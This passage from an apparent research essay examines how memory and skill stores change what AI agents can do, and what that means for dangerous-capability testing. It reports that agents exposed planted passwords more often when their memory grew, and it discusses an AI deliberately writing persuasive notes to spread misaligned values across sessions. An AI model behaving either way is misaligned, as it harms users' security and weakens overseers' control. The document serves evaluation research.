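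An experiment with coding agents is more convincing because it needed no judge. The researchers planted unique passwords in the agents' files and searched the output for them. They kept the agent's note about each task the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes around it. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the share of the 20 tasks in which the agent exposed a password rose from zero to between 10% and 35%. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another. The difference is only four tasks, but it suggests that testers shouldn't assume a warm-start result from one platform holds on another.

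These results show that unsafe behaviour can increase with memory, but they don't measure dangerous capability. An agent that can read a password can also print it, so the extra notes made these agents less careful without making them able to do anything new. It remains open whether a claim that an agent lacks a dangerous capability would still hold after the agent accumulates memory.

The method could still test an inability claim if testers replaced the emails with proxy tasks and counted successes instead of violations. The researchers excluded cases where the assistant also misbehaved without memory, but testers would have to include successes with an empty memory store, because any such success would immediately disprove the claim.

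### Two benchmarks from September 2026

Ding and colleagues found a lack of benchmarks that follow skills over time. They also found that most benchmarks recorded only whether an agent passed or failed, not token costs, delays or types of error. Two benchmarks published in September 2026 fill some of these gaps.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from MUSE-Autoskill's, tested agents trading in simulated markets based partly on real trading records. Each agent learned from five episodes. The researchers saved its notes or skills before the first episode and after each one, then tested the agent with read-only copies on episodes it hadn't learned from. Some sequences of episodes stayed with one kind of market. Others switched to unrelated markets after two episodes, to test what the agent forgot, and others reversed a pattern it had learned.

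As controls, the researchers ran an agent that saved nothing through the same stream, and retested each learning agent with its store switched off. The gains below are relative to the agent that saved nothing, on the benchmark's own scale.

| Method | Gain in similar markets | Gain in changed markets | Streams where an earlier skill got worse | Average loss in those streams | Tokens used (millions) |
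|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves nothing | 0 | 0 | 23.6% | 3.1 | 34 |
| Consolidated Memory | −0.04 | 0.06 | 16.7% | 2.8 | 35 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 13.4% | 3.3 | 64 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 20.8% | 5.6 | 70 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 21.3% | 3.4 | 121 |

The agent that saved nothing got worse in almost a quarter of the streams, although it had learned nothing it could forget. Without this control, a tester would have mistaken random variation for forgetting. SkillOpt got worse no more often than the control, but its losses were much larger. Switching off its skills hardly changed its average score on unseen episodes, so it is unclear how much the skills contributed to its gain in similar markets. No method reliably adapted when a pattern reversed.

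The agents also failed to save some of their best ideas. At each update, the software proposed several new versions of a skill and chose whether to save one. Depending on how strictly it chose, it captured 69% or 47% of the improvement possible with the best choices. An agent's store may therefore understate what the same agent would have learned with better luck or a better way of choosing. Testers could allow for this by also running the proxy tasks with the rejected versions.

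Another result gives some support to the snapshot view, which relies on fine-tuning to reveal what a model could later learn. Skills written by a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score by 1.96, while fine-tuning on Qwen3.8-Max's records raised it by 2.19. A tester who fine-tuned the smaller model would therefore have found at least as much improvement as the skills produced. For a 4-billion-parameter model, however, the skills added 0.27 and fine-tuning only 0.14.

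The other benchmark, *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026), has 17 streams built from 802 existing tasks. Each stream has three to six stages, and each stage gives agents additional tools, skills or specialist agents without removing any. The researchers tested systems that started afresh at every stage and systems that carried over what they had learned. For each type, the table shows the learning method that did best on business workflows and how that method did on Agents' Last Exam, a harder collection.

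| What each stage adds | Learning method | Business workflows solved | Agents' Last Exam tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | MemToolAgent, which keeps memories of tool use | 30.2% → 38.6% | 12.2% → 10.1% |
| Skills | GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions | 18.9% → 24.1% | 8.3% → 7.4% |
| Specialist agents | Meta-Harness, which rewrites the scaffold's code | 8.8% → 18.5% | 4.2% → 3.2% |

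The drops in the last column amount to about one task each, so they are best read as no gain. A tester who used only one of the two collections would have reached a very different conclusion about how much agents learn. The gains could also require many more tokens. On the workflows, MemToolAgent used 148 million tokens, while the system that learned nothing used 76 million.

Adding specialist agents sometimes made systems worse at tasks they had been able to do. A system that learned nothing lost up to 34.7% of its earlier performance when it had more specialists to choose from, although everything the old tasks required was still available. In the business workflows, Ke and colleagues found that the lead agent had often stopped calling specialists it had previously used with success. A customer can easily reverse this kind of loss by removing the specialists that aren't needed. A larger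 set of tools, by contrast, raised the success rate on the workflows from 26.0% to 30.2%. Testers should therefore run proxy tasks both with everything the agent has collected and with only the relevant part.

Both benchmarks are short compared with months of use. Lin and colleagues' agents, for example, had five opportunities to learn. Neither benchmark includes tasks chosen to represent a dangerous capability.

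### The missing test of a dangerous capability

No developer or testing institute appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation that starts from a store the agent built up in use. The closest published experiment is in *Co-RedTeam* (2026), which describes a system of agents that finds and exploits security flaws in software. Its purpose is to show that the system works, and it doesn't test an inability claim. It compares four versions:

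| Version | Memory at the start | Can the system add to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | No | Levels off early |
| Static memory | Curated security knowledge | No | Better at first than no memory, then levels off |
| Cold start | Empty | Yes | Keeps improving and gradually closes the gap with the warm start |
| Warm start | Curated security knowledge | Yes | Best overall |

The warm start in *Co-RedTeam* used curated knowledge rather than a store from earlier deployment. The system that could add to its curated notes ended up ahead of the one that couldn't, so testing an agent with expert-written notes alone can underestimate the most it could achieve. Better notes might have given an upper limit, but testers couldn't know that without also letting an agent add to them.

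The result also makes it harder to excuse the lack of a proper warm-start evaluation. The systems that could learn kept improving after the others had stopped, and the task, exploiting software flaws, is close to the cyber capabilities that developers already test for.

### What a synthetic history leaves out

The main objection to manufactured histories is that they lack the long causal chains of real work. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that testers may be unable to reproduce the selection that decides which memories survive. It covers harmful values that spread from one session to the next through shared memory. An AI that wants to influence later sessions has a reason to write persuasive notes, so a rare attitude could become common over a long deployment.

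The objection applies less to capabilities. A useful script spreads because it works, and it may also work in a simulated history. But even careful simulations omit some causes. The synthetic emails in *Remembering More, Risking More* followed 13 connected storylines over 670 days, so later messages were consistent with earlier ones. But the emails were fixed in advance, so nothing the assistant wrote could change what arrived next.

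Testers can reproduce some of these causes by simulating an environment instead of a list of tasks. The web-hosting agent could maintain a set of practice servers for 150 tasks, with its changes carrying over from each task to the next. If it opens a port and doesn't close it, a later task can begin with an intrusion through that port. The agents on the simulated island learned in this way for 30 hours, and nobody had to plan which of their discoveries would lead to others.

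A simulation's designers decide what it contains. Real customers have unusual machines, colleagues who explain things and documents that no tester has seen. A simulation is therefore likely to be better at revealing general techniques an agent works out for itself than what it learns from a particular customer.

### Tests on agents in use and forecasts from short histories

A developer can avoid the problem of realism by copying the memory and skill stores of deployed agents and running proxy tasks on the copies, because real use produced their contents. But this testing can detect an ability only after an agent has acquired it. If the developer copies stores every 30 days and needs a week for testing, an agent could have a dangerous ability for 37 days before anyone knows. Redwood Research also points out that the auditing team may be busy with the next model.

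A staggered release would reduce the delay. The developer could give the agent to a small group of closely monitored customers three months before everyone else and keep testing those customers' agents with the memory and skills they accumulate. Most other agents would then have shorter histories than the ones already tested. For this to work, the early customers would have to use their agents as heavily as the heaviest later users. Even then, the group might not include a customer whose data makes an agent much more capable.

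The alternative is to extrapolate. If testers can only run histories of 150 tasks but customers' agents will complete 600, they have to extend the growth curve to four times the longest history they measured. Several curves may fit the same few points, some levelling off and others continuing to rise. The amount of text in the store is a poor guide to which curve is right, because some of Lin and colleagues' agents wrote longer and longer skills and still did no better than an agent that saved nothing.

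Testers can check a forecast on data they already have by fitting the curve to the first 70 tasks and predicting the score after 150. If that prediction fails, they have no reason to trust one for 600 tasks. If it succeeds, the longer forecast is more plausible, but a single useful discovery after the 400th task could still make it wrong.

### Comparing predictions with later measurements

An experiment could settle the dispute over synthetic histories. Before release, the developer would use synthetic histories to predict how agents will score on a set of test tasks after completing 150 real tasks, and would record the predictions where it can't revise them. Once customers' agents reach 150 tasks, the developer would run the same test tasks using read-only copies of those agents' memory and skill stores, and compare the scores with its predictions.

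The comparison needs some harmless abilities that agents lack at first and gain through use, such as repairing a rare type of database. If the developer correctly predicts that agents will still score zero on break-ins, the method may have worked, or there may have been no change to predict. Correctly predicting that success at database repair will rise from 0% to 30% would be much stronger evidence that the method works.

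Synthetic histories can predict the average result accurately and still miss the most capable agent. Suppose they predict 30% and the real agents average 32%, but one reaches 70%. That agent matters most for an inability claim, so the developer should predict an upper limit for individual agents and count how many exceed it. A random sample could again miss rare cases, so the developer should also test the agents with the longest histories and the most unusual work.

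The method would deserve some trust if its upper limits held for several harmless abilities, different kinds of customer and at least two successive models. If a real agent exceeded its limit by a few points, the developer could add that error to the safety margin. If agents often exceeded their limits by more than the margin, developers could still use synthetic histories to detect that an agent had become dangerous, but not to support a claim that it wouldn't become dangerous.
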